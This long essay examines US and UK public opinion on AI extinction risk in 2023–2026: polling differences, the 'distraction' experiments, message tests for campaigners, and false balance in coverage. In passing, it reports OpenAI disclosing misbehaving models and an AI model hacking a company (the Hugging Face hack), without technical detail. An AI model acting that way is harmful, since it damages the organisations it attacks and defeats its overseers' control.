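Podcasts add a host whom listeners feel they know. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described this one-sided friendship with television and radio presenters in 1956 and called it parasocial interaction. A listener who has spent two hundred hours with Steven Bartlett may accept a guest partly because Bartlett seems to. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 31% of Americans who hear news on podcasts said they trusted it more than news from other sources, and 15% said they trusted it less. But people choose their podcasts, so they may well trust shows they already agreed with. To test whether the host makes a difference, a researcher would have to keep Hinton's words the same and vary which host appeared to agree with him.

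### YouGov's repeated question

Polls reach people who would never attend a book talk or listen to an interview about AI, although they can't show what those people have heard. The most useful polls repeat the same question. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI could wipe out humanity. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% by late 2024, then rose to 43% in mid-2025.

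April 2023 is a poor baseline because the warnings had already begun. The open letter asking for a six-month pause and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had come out only weeks earlier. Concern then fell over a year and a half in which Hinton appeared on *60 Minutes*, Leike resigned and podcasts continued to cover the subject. A burst of news may raise concern only temporarily, or people may by then have used ChatGPT for tasks such as homework and found it harmless.

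The 2023 YouGov survey is weak evidence against that last idea. In it, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. But frequent users also tend to be younger and probably read more about AI, so their concern may not come from using the tools.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a political split in September 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

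If hearing a warning were enough to persuade people, the figure for conservatives should have gone up too. They have had the same three years of warnings as everyone else, and Coxon appeared on both CNN and Fox News on the same evening. Politics is the obvious possible explanation. Trump calls the danger a hoax, and his supporters may be taking their cue from him while his opponents react against him. If so, many people's answers depend less on the guest's argument than on which politicians seem to agree with it.

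The split is probably recent. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychology studies, found in undated research that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. All the personal characteristics it looked at, including politics, together explained only 8% of the differences between people. But the research averaged concern over many worries about AI, so it isn't a direct comparison.

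### Why the polls can't be joined together

Several polls about the dangers of AI came out in September 2026. Besides those from Politico and Quinnipiac, they included CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and The Economist's regular poll, published as YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Earlier in the summer, Jain had published a poll on the same subject for the magazine The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The "don't care" in its title refers to how voters rank AI among political issues, which the next section covers. The five polls all used different questions.

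| Poll | When | What people were responding to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Early 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of registered voters said likely |
| Politico (The Express Tribune) | 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
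| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

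Differences in wording could explain most of the apparent rise in fear of extinction from Jain's 27% in June to Quinnipiac's 73% in September, which readers would otherwise probably credit to Coxon. Jain's figure counts voters who thought extinction was likely, while Quinnipiac's counts people who were at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" be a threat. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction would reasonably answer no to Jain and yes to Quinnipiac on the same day.

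"Concerned" is an ambiguous word in a survey because it mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be. Someone who expects to die because of AI and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand, but finds even that appalling, would both tick "very concerned".

People's answers to such questions also aren't very logical. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should be concerned that "a technology" will end the human race as are concerned that AI will. In early 2026, 41% were concerned about "a technology", slightly below the 43% who were concerned about AI in mid-2025. The difference is within the usual margin of error, and opinion may have shifted in between, but nuclear weapons are a technology too, so the figure should have been well above 43%. Presumably the word "technology" makes people think of everyday devices such as phones.

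The answer options matter just as much. Politico's 63% combines the 17% who thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, the 20% who called the risk significant and the 26% who called it moderate. It is unclear what probability respondents had in mind when they called the risk moderate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described these judgements about risk as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described them as terror. Jain's "likely" probably best matches Politico's top two answers, which 37% of respondents chose. That is ten points above Jain's 27%, rather than 36. The polls also sampled different groups, with Jain's covering registered voters and Politico's covering all adults.

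Polls from the same month are an even clearer example. Politico asked whether development should pause because AI is already good enough or continue because of the benefits, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four answers, including slowing down. Only 30% wanted to stop until someone could check that the systems were safe, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS summed up its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". Campaigners on either side of the pause debate could therefore cite a respectable September poll.

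Some polls ask people to compare AI with other dangers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adults in August 2025 to choose up to three likeliest causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. A question like this could miss even a doubling of someone's fear of AI if they feared three other things more. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities instead asked 2,444 adults about the chance of extinction within ten years and within fifty. Most later polls give no deadline, so they omit the detail that made Coxon's warning so alarming.

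Polls are still useful. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five good surveys to see which findings held despite differences in wording. In Pew's survey, which offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle. Other surveys had quite different numbers, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. The polls on extinction support a similarly modest conclusion. By September 2026, a large share of Americans took the possibility seriously, from about a quarter to about three quarters depending on what counts as taking it seriously.

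### Did the September warnings cause anything?

Landymore writes that the public is by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying". The Politico poll began five days after Coxon's posts and one day after the New York Times reported Amodei's call for a slowdown, so the timing is consistent with their having influenced respondents. But a single poll taken afterward can't show that agreement rose without an earlier poll that asked the same question.

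Quinnipiac has asked more than once whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, a less dramatic question than whether it will cause extinction. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, after three weeks of the most intense coverage of AI extinction to date, the figure was 53%. The 11-point rise came in the year before Coxon resigned, when the news was mostly about jobs, schools and data centres.

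Fear of extinction may have risen sharply in September even though this figure didn't change, since extinction isn't really a day-to-day matter. But the result still counts against the idea that the September alarm made Americans more negative about AI in general, because their views had already worsened before then.

Even a clear rise in concern would have several possible causes. In the same few weeks, Coxon resigned, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown, OpenAI disclosed more cases of misbehaving models, and the midterm campaigns argued about data centres. People also kept using AI systems as they improved. An interview with Coxon covered some of these events, so a viewer who became worried might have been persuaded by his argument or by the news that a model had hacked a company. Asking people whether they had seen the interview wouldn't isolate its effect, because people who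 watch interviews about AI already differ from those who don't.

Suppose a pollster had happened to be interviewing people about AI from 6 to 11 September. People who answered on the 7th would be similar in most ways to those who answered on the 10th, except that the second group answered after the posts. Comparing the two groups would come close to an experiment on the combined effect of the posts, interviews and replies, though it couldn't isolate the effect of the interviews. Regular surveys are too infrequent for this comparison. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, and the two YouGov series it follows, about automation at work and whether robots will surpass human intelligence, come out only twice a year.

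### *The Day After*

Researchers had a better opportunity in 1983 because they knew in advance when the American network ABC would broadcast *The Day After*. In the film, a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and slowly kills the survivors in a nearby town. About 100 million people watched it on 20 November. Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film would persuade the public to back one, and conservatives feared it would.

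In a study published in 1986, William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans before and just after the broadcast of *The Day After* and found little change in their opinions on nuclear policy, contrary to what both supporters and critics of the film had expected. Psychologists including Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found more change in beliefs about what the film depicted, such as what it would be like to survive a nuclear war. Viewers seem to have learned what the film showed them without drawing the political conclusion that campaigners hoped for.

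The surveys also had weaknesses. ABC had promoted the film for weeks and newspapers had argued about it, so people interviewed before the broadcast had already heard a good deal about it. ABC followed the film with a live discussion with guests including Henry Kissinger and Carl Sagan, so people interviewed afterwards may have been responding to the discussion as well as the film.

Films and other warnings about AI should have larger effects than *The Day After* did, because many people watching a video about superintelligence are closer to the Harvard newcomers and have no settled view to defend. By 1983 Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for 38 years. Nearly everyone already believed that nuclear war was possible and would be horrific, and most had an opinion about the Soviet Union, so they had little to learn from the film. The effects of AI warnings should shrink as the subject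 becomes familiar and people sort themselves into political camps, which YouGov's figures suggest is already happening.

Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David a month before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". He later signed a major arms treaty with the Soviet Union. How much the film contributed to that is disputed, since he had disliked nuclear weapons for years and the Soviet leadership had changed in the meantime. But Abramovitch and Chen may have been right to concede that an audience of only the president could matter as much as a billion ordinary viewers.

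## Whether warnings displace other concerns or lead to action

Critics of the coverage fear that someone who leaves an interview more worried about extinction may worry less about the harm AI does today. Campaigners fear that people may worry about both and do nothing. Researchers have tested the critics' prediction quite well, at least for individual readers. The evidence on whether people act is messier, and campaigners produced much of it.

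### Three experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the critics' prediction, which they call the "distraction hypothesis". They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they couldn't change them to fit the results.

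Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about AI catastrophe, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The headlines were based on real ones, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

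Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be able to cause it, "likelihood" meant the chance that it would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings, compared with seeing no headlines.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
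|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

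An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four would probably have looked significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven figures for present harms are also positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. If anything, reading about extinction seems to have made people slightly more willing to believe that AI can do other kinds of damage.

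The exception, which is also the largest number in the table, comes from the second study. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The third study found a small rise. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the second study's. The second study included Britons and had each person rate one statement of each kind, while the third was all American and had people rate every statement. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, or the fall might have been due to chance. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the findings. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in the text, where they say they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

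Their ratings also look like a crude measure of concern. People rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms, which is reasonable, but rated the impact of the two about the same. Taken literally, this means the end of humanity would matter about as much as job losses and biased software. Perhaps people gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad, or didn't really picture the catastrophe.

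Even so, the experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, and they have influenced the debate. Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, called the paper a good opportunity to admit he had been wrong, though he said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

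"Automatically" is a sensible qualification, because participants saw five headlines once and answered a few minutes later, which can't show what three years of such headlines would do. Readers can also worry about two risks at once more easily than an editor can put both at the top of the front page. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether concern about extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention from other subjects. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

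### Money and lawmakers' time

The burst of warnings in spring 2023 offers a rough test of those wider effects. President Biden's executive order on AI that October also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which suggests that extinction had not pushed other subjects aside in Washington. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' view better, since three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction and only one covered democracy and rights. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling the more immediate harms.

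Charities that work on present harms from AI did not lose their funders in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Ford also increased its yearly funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the spring.

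*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from immediate concerns into premises and finds them "largely unsupported", because attention to those concerns hadn't fallen and had sometimes grown. But nearly everything to do with AI got more attention and money after ChatGPT, so a critic could accept this evidence and still argue that bias would have received even more without the talk of extinction. Testing that claim would require a comparison, such as between two similar legislatures of which only one held hearings on extinction, and nobody seems to have found a suitable pair.

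Narayanan has considered distraction at this level too, and doesn't think it has happened. He says that people worried about AI safety and people worried about AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since the executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

### Worried voters with other priorities

AI has low salience, meaning that people consider it less important than other issues, even among those who think it will probably kill them. In Jain's summer poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI off their list.

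Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues, so about two thirds of the people who gave AI priority must have had some other reason. Roughly 7% of voters who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with 5 or 6% of all voters. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

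The poll's title is a little unfair in saying that these voters "don't care". Someone who has only two choices and can't afford their rent may care about AI and still list other things. It is also easy to call extinction "likely" in a survey, and many people who do may not believe it the way they believe their rent is due. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to change this.

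*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 74% thought AI would become a more important political issue and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But it's easy to favour an off switch when a pollster suggests one, and people can expect an issue to become more important without planning to base their vote on it.

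The midterm elections came eight weeks after Coxon's posts. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. All other issues shared the remaining three in ten or so, which means AI was the main concern of at most a minority. Most voters were also worried about petrol and grocery prices.

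Large majorities of voters did, however, oppose building data centres in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Polls may record some concern about AI as concern about the economy, since a voter whose electricity bill has doubled because of a data centre, or who fears losing a job to AI, could reasonably name the economy as the top issue. Polls that ask about "AI" may therefore understate how much it affects votes, though they probably don't miss many people whose votes are based on extinction risk.

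### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to make the public care about AI risk, one for the campaigning agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have an interest in the kind of campaign they recommend. But they take the risk of extinction seriously and write as members of the AI safety community, so they weren't looking for reasons to dismiss it.

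They note that no mass movement had formed after nearly three years of prominent warnings. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose a little when the 2023 statement came out but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide his family linked to a chatbot, was widely covered in the news. They admit that searches are volatile, and a sudden rise in curiosity does not amount to a movement.

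They then offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are borrowing these ideas from other subjects and have no experiments showing that the ideas apply to AI. The claim about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death cling to their existing worldview. The support for that theory is weak, because Many Labs 4, a replication project involving many laboratories, failed to reproduce its best-known effect.

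Their main evidence is a message test on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time seeing four messages and picking the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction were in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last.

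This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't rate them all highly. But it can't show whether even the top-ranked message would lead anyone to act, or whether the lowest-ranked one is worse than no message at all. Because each theme had only three messages, one poor message could also pull down the theme's average. The mental health theme would have scored about zero, the midpoint, without its message about a chatbot therapist, which did very badly.

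The summary also overstates the result by putting extinction last "across all demographics". In the paper, extinction came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore win the test and still lead people to retrain rather than sign a petition.

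A British trial came closer to measuring action. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, on Manifund, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had sought money to investigate what it called a "mobilization gap" between concern about AI and participation. In March 2026 it ran a preregistered experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index out of 100, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur.

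Over a quarter of all participants in the trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this overall figure doesn't show that any one topic produced more signatures than another. A score of 14 also doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Still, extinction ranked last in two tests that used different methods in different countries, which is fairly strong evidence that warning about it is a poor way to get the average person to act.

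Jobs worked best in the American test but only moderately well in the British one, where the environment, which the American test didn't include, came first. The most alarming subject isn't necessarily the one most likely to move people to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons to be the subject most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

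The entrepreneur's post also compares real campaigns. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states were opposing data centres. But signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and the protest wasn't purely about extinction. According to Transformer, another group co-organised it, and many marchers were worried about water use or about AI copying artists' work.

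Averages can also hide a small group of very committed people. A message that bored 99% of Americans and turned the other 1% into activists would come last in tests like these, but it would still create a movement of more than three million people. Warnings about extinction haven't produced such a movement so far, but message tests aren't designed to detect one.

### Fear and something to do about it

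In a 1965 study of how frightening messages affect behaviour, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students leaflets about the danger of tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also got a map showing the campus health centre and were asked to work out when they could go. About 28% of the students who got both a leaflet and these instructions went for an injection, compared with 3% of those who got only a leaflet. The more frightening leaflets changed what students said they intended to do but didn't lead more of them to get an injection. The instructions had no effect on students who hadn't read about the danger.

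In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who feel threatened ask themselves whether any action would work and whether they could take it. If both answers are yes, she argued, they try to reduce the danger. If not, they try to reduce the fear, for instance by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is manipulative. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers and found that frightening messages generally worked, and worked better when they told people what to do. They found no circumstances in which fear made things worse, which is another reason to doubt that people reject a message just because it mentions death.

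These results apply only partly to AI. A tetanus injection protects the person who gets it, but individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from superintelligence. Most people can easily email a politician, but doing so may not help, and even ControlAI thinks its campaign will probably fail. The research still suggests that Forlini was right to want a remedy alongside the warning, and it may explain why the Siliconversations video produced so many emails.

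An Oxford master's student gave 1,200 Americans either no article or one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One was frightening, one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article most increased both people's estimate of the danger and their support for a six-month pause. It raised the share who gave the danger the highest rating from 2% to 9%. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they thought regulation would work, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. The study used only one article for each tone, so other features of the writing could also explain the differences.

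These findings point the other way from the message tests but don't contradict them, because extinction may motivate people less than jobs or the environment and still have some effect. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which about 100 people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. His figures are much weaker evidence than the Oxford experiment because he had no control group and asked people to judge how their own views had changed, which encourages them to give the answer the material was obviously meant to produce.

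Warnings of extinction seem to have been more effective with politicians than with the public, judging by ControlAI's list of parliamentary supporters. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes an open letter of August 2025, signed by more than 60 British politicians, about Google DeepMind's failure to keep its safety commitments, though that is a more specific grievance than extinction. Witte's theory would still predict some difference between politicians and the public, because a frightened member of parliament can ask a question in the chamber or propose an amendment, whereas most voters have nothing comparable to do.

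### Starting with nearer harms

Campaigners can cover several subjects in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which Americans turned a dial to show how they felt while listening to a script. The script began with jobs, children and data centres, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with proposed rules.

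In the July version, the researchers cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August the details of the Hugging Face hack had come out, so the researchers told that story instead. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe, which had sounded speculative in July, now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

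The researchers had changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect precisely. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that people need an example before they can believe in an unfamiliar danger. The earlier American and British message tests might also give different results now, because both took place before the hack, when there was no such example to include in extinction messages.

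Engagious also found that people supported the proposed rules, which included testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that wants only those rules may not need to mention extinction, but MIRI does because it wants a worldwide halt.

Choosing messages because they test well also raises a question of honesty. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposes most restrictions on AI development, says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong. He objects to groups that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. His complaint is fair if a group talks about water use only because its real worry polls badly, but much less fair to people who care about both. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to connect the two openly.

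Their plan depends on that connection. They hope that public anger about chatbots and teenagers will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for harm, which could later apply to more dangerous systems. The entrepreneur's post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped bring about the Act, which now covers much more than the content that harmed her. But extending a law from one online harm to others is a smaller step than extending rules for chatbots to superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would not stop a company from losing control of its most powerful model.

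## Whether hearing opposing views improves understanding

The people in those message tests heard only the campaigners' case, and viewers of Coxon's interviews mostly heard only his. At the Harvard event, a moderator raised objections, but Soares was the only advocate on stage. It seems obvious that audiences would learn more if somebody argued back. John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason in 1859 when he wrote that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that."

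A guest who appears alone can choose which objections to mention. The host may raise others, but has usually prepared for only a few days, while the guest may have been arguing about the subject for years. When Kokotajlo gave no real answer to Douthat's point about customers who prefer a human plumber, the conversation moved on. If an economist had also been a guest, they might have pressed him. Listeners who hear two people answer each other can also compare their reasons and find the step where they disagree. That is much harder when the two appear a week apart, as Kokotajlo and Narayanan did on *Hard Fork*.

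AI researchers also disagree so widely that no single guest can represent them. Someone who has heard only Yudkowsky or only LeCun will have a mistaken idea of what researchers think, even if the guest described his own views honestly.

For years, reporters covering climate change and vaccines gave equal time to one person from each side, which often left audiences worse informed. This format is still the usual remedy for one-sided coverage.

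### Equal time for unequal claims

For *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) read 636 stories about global warming that four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming, about 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what climate scientists were saying. Only 6% leaned towards the sceptics, but readers could easily have concluded from the coverage that scientists were evenly split.

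Reporters understandably wrote this way because checking a scientific claim takes time and expertise, while finding someone who disputes it takes a phone call. Boykoff and Boykoff quote earlier researchers who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". A reporter writing about Coxon on a six o'clock deadline can't find out whether trained systems develop stable goals, but can find a professor who says they don't.

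Newspapers have since improved. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) updated the 2004 study, which academics were still citing as evidence of a current problem. It sampled 4,856 articles that 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries published between 2005 and 2019. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% described the science accurately, fewer than 6% were falsely balanced, and about 4% denied or played down the human role. Some conservative papers, such as the Daily Mail and Canada's National Post, did worse than their competitors.

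The 53% and 6% figures aren't directly comparable, because only two newspapers are in both samples and the later sample includes letters and editorials. But McAllister and colleagues found signs of improvement during the fifteen years they studied. The decline therefore seems to be real, which suggests that newsrooms can reduce false balance.

False balance may also move to a new subject. In an interview with the podcast Planet Critical, McAllister said that newspapers now get the science right but still give sceptics too much room in coverage of what to do about climate change. AI stories may similarly mix settled and disputed questions. Coxon, Hubinger and most of their critics agree that today's chatbots aren't about to kill everyone, so equal time on that question would mislead people. But they disagree about what a superintelligence would do.

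### What readers conclude from a quarrel

Content analyses can show that a story is unbalanced, but only experiments can show how it affects readers. Much of the early work used the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, which spread after the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a now discredited paper in 1998. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Sticking with the truth* (2013) blamed "balanced" coverage for helping to keep that claim alive.

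Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly gave 327 people one of four articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one only claims against it, one only claims for it, and one was about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. The statistical analysis suggested that they were less certain because they thought experts were divided.

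An obvious fix for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter quotes both sides and also says how experts divide. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested an unusually detailed version by giving people the exact figures. In one experiment, 393 Americans each saw a statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on some statements, such as that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars (93% agreed and 2% disagreed). It was split on others, such as that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed).

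Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side. Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments, so they had no reason to think that the two economists spoke for equal numbers of colleagues. Even so, when the panel was nearly unanimous, participants who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists than those who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. When the panel was split, the comments made little difference.

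Koehler had found something similar with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films, and some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. Those who read the excerpts found it harder to tell the widely praised films from the mediocre ones, although the effect was fairly small. At the end of one version of the study, participants rated how much the critics had agreed overall. People who had read the extreme reviews saw less agreement (an average of 2.5) than people who had seen only the counts (3.6), while a third group, which had read two typical reviews of each film, saw more (4.5).

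In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian's argument lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree. This happened even when a scientist's view appeared next to the argument, and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. But participants who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientists' position.

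The two sets of results are probably compatible, because they seem to answer different questions. Everyone in Koehler's experiments saw the figures, so he measured how much a dispute harmed the understanding of people who already had them. Imundo and Rapp measured how much a statement about how experts divide helped people who had just read a contrarian. Such a statement can easily help more than the dispute hurts, and people who see both can still be a little less well informed than people who see only the statement.

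These were all short written texts. Koehler suspected that a video of two experts debating would distort people's impressions more than two written comments did, because video is more vivid. A television program may also spend ten minutes on the debate and only ten seconds on the sentence about expert opinion.

### How far the lesson applies to AI

In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, David Rapp recommends telling audiences about a consensus "if it exists". About 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction, so a reporter who treated either LeCun or Yudkowsky as the equivalent of a climate contrarian would be implying a consensus that doesn't exist.

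Koehler's results suggest that giving opposing views equal time does less harm in a divided field like AI risk, because comments from two opponents hardly changed people's impressions when experts were split. But the economists in his study could only agree, disagree or be uncertain. Researchers asked about extinction can give any probability from 0 to 100%, so two guests can give a false impression of how far apart researchers' estimates are.

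Suppose a programme invites one guest who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% and another who puts it near zero. A viewer with no other information might average the two and get about 48%, more than nine times the median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Or the viewer might conclude that half the field expects catastrophe and the other half thinks it is nonsense.

Now suppose the programme invites only one guest, who says 5%. The viewer learns the field's middle estimate but not how widely estimates vary, and wouldn't guess that some researchers think catastrophe is more likely than not. The group that read two typical film reviews made a similar mistake.

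A larger panel would help show the spread of opinion. In 2014 the comedian John Oliver staged a climate debate with 97 scientists on one side and three people on the other to illustrate the balance of views, but this format is impractical for regular television. A presenter could more easily say, "In a 2023 survey, half of AI researchers put the chance at 5% or lower, but many put it at 10% or more." That takes about ten seconds, so it would fit into even a short interview.

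A presenter who said "most experts think extinction is unlikely" in the tone used for the causes of global warming would make guesses sound like a finding. Climate scientists agree because of more than a century of measurements, while AI researchers are guessing about machines that nobody has built. It also isn't clear who the experts are, since many people who build AI have never studied the arguments about losing control of it.

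People who give the same percentage can also disagree about what to do. Of two people who put the risk at 5%, one may want to halt AI development at once and the other may think the benefits are worth the risk. A producer who looks for one "doomer" and one "sceptic" could miss that disagreement, which is the one that matters most to a voter.

### Opinions, facts and reasons

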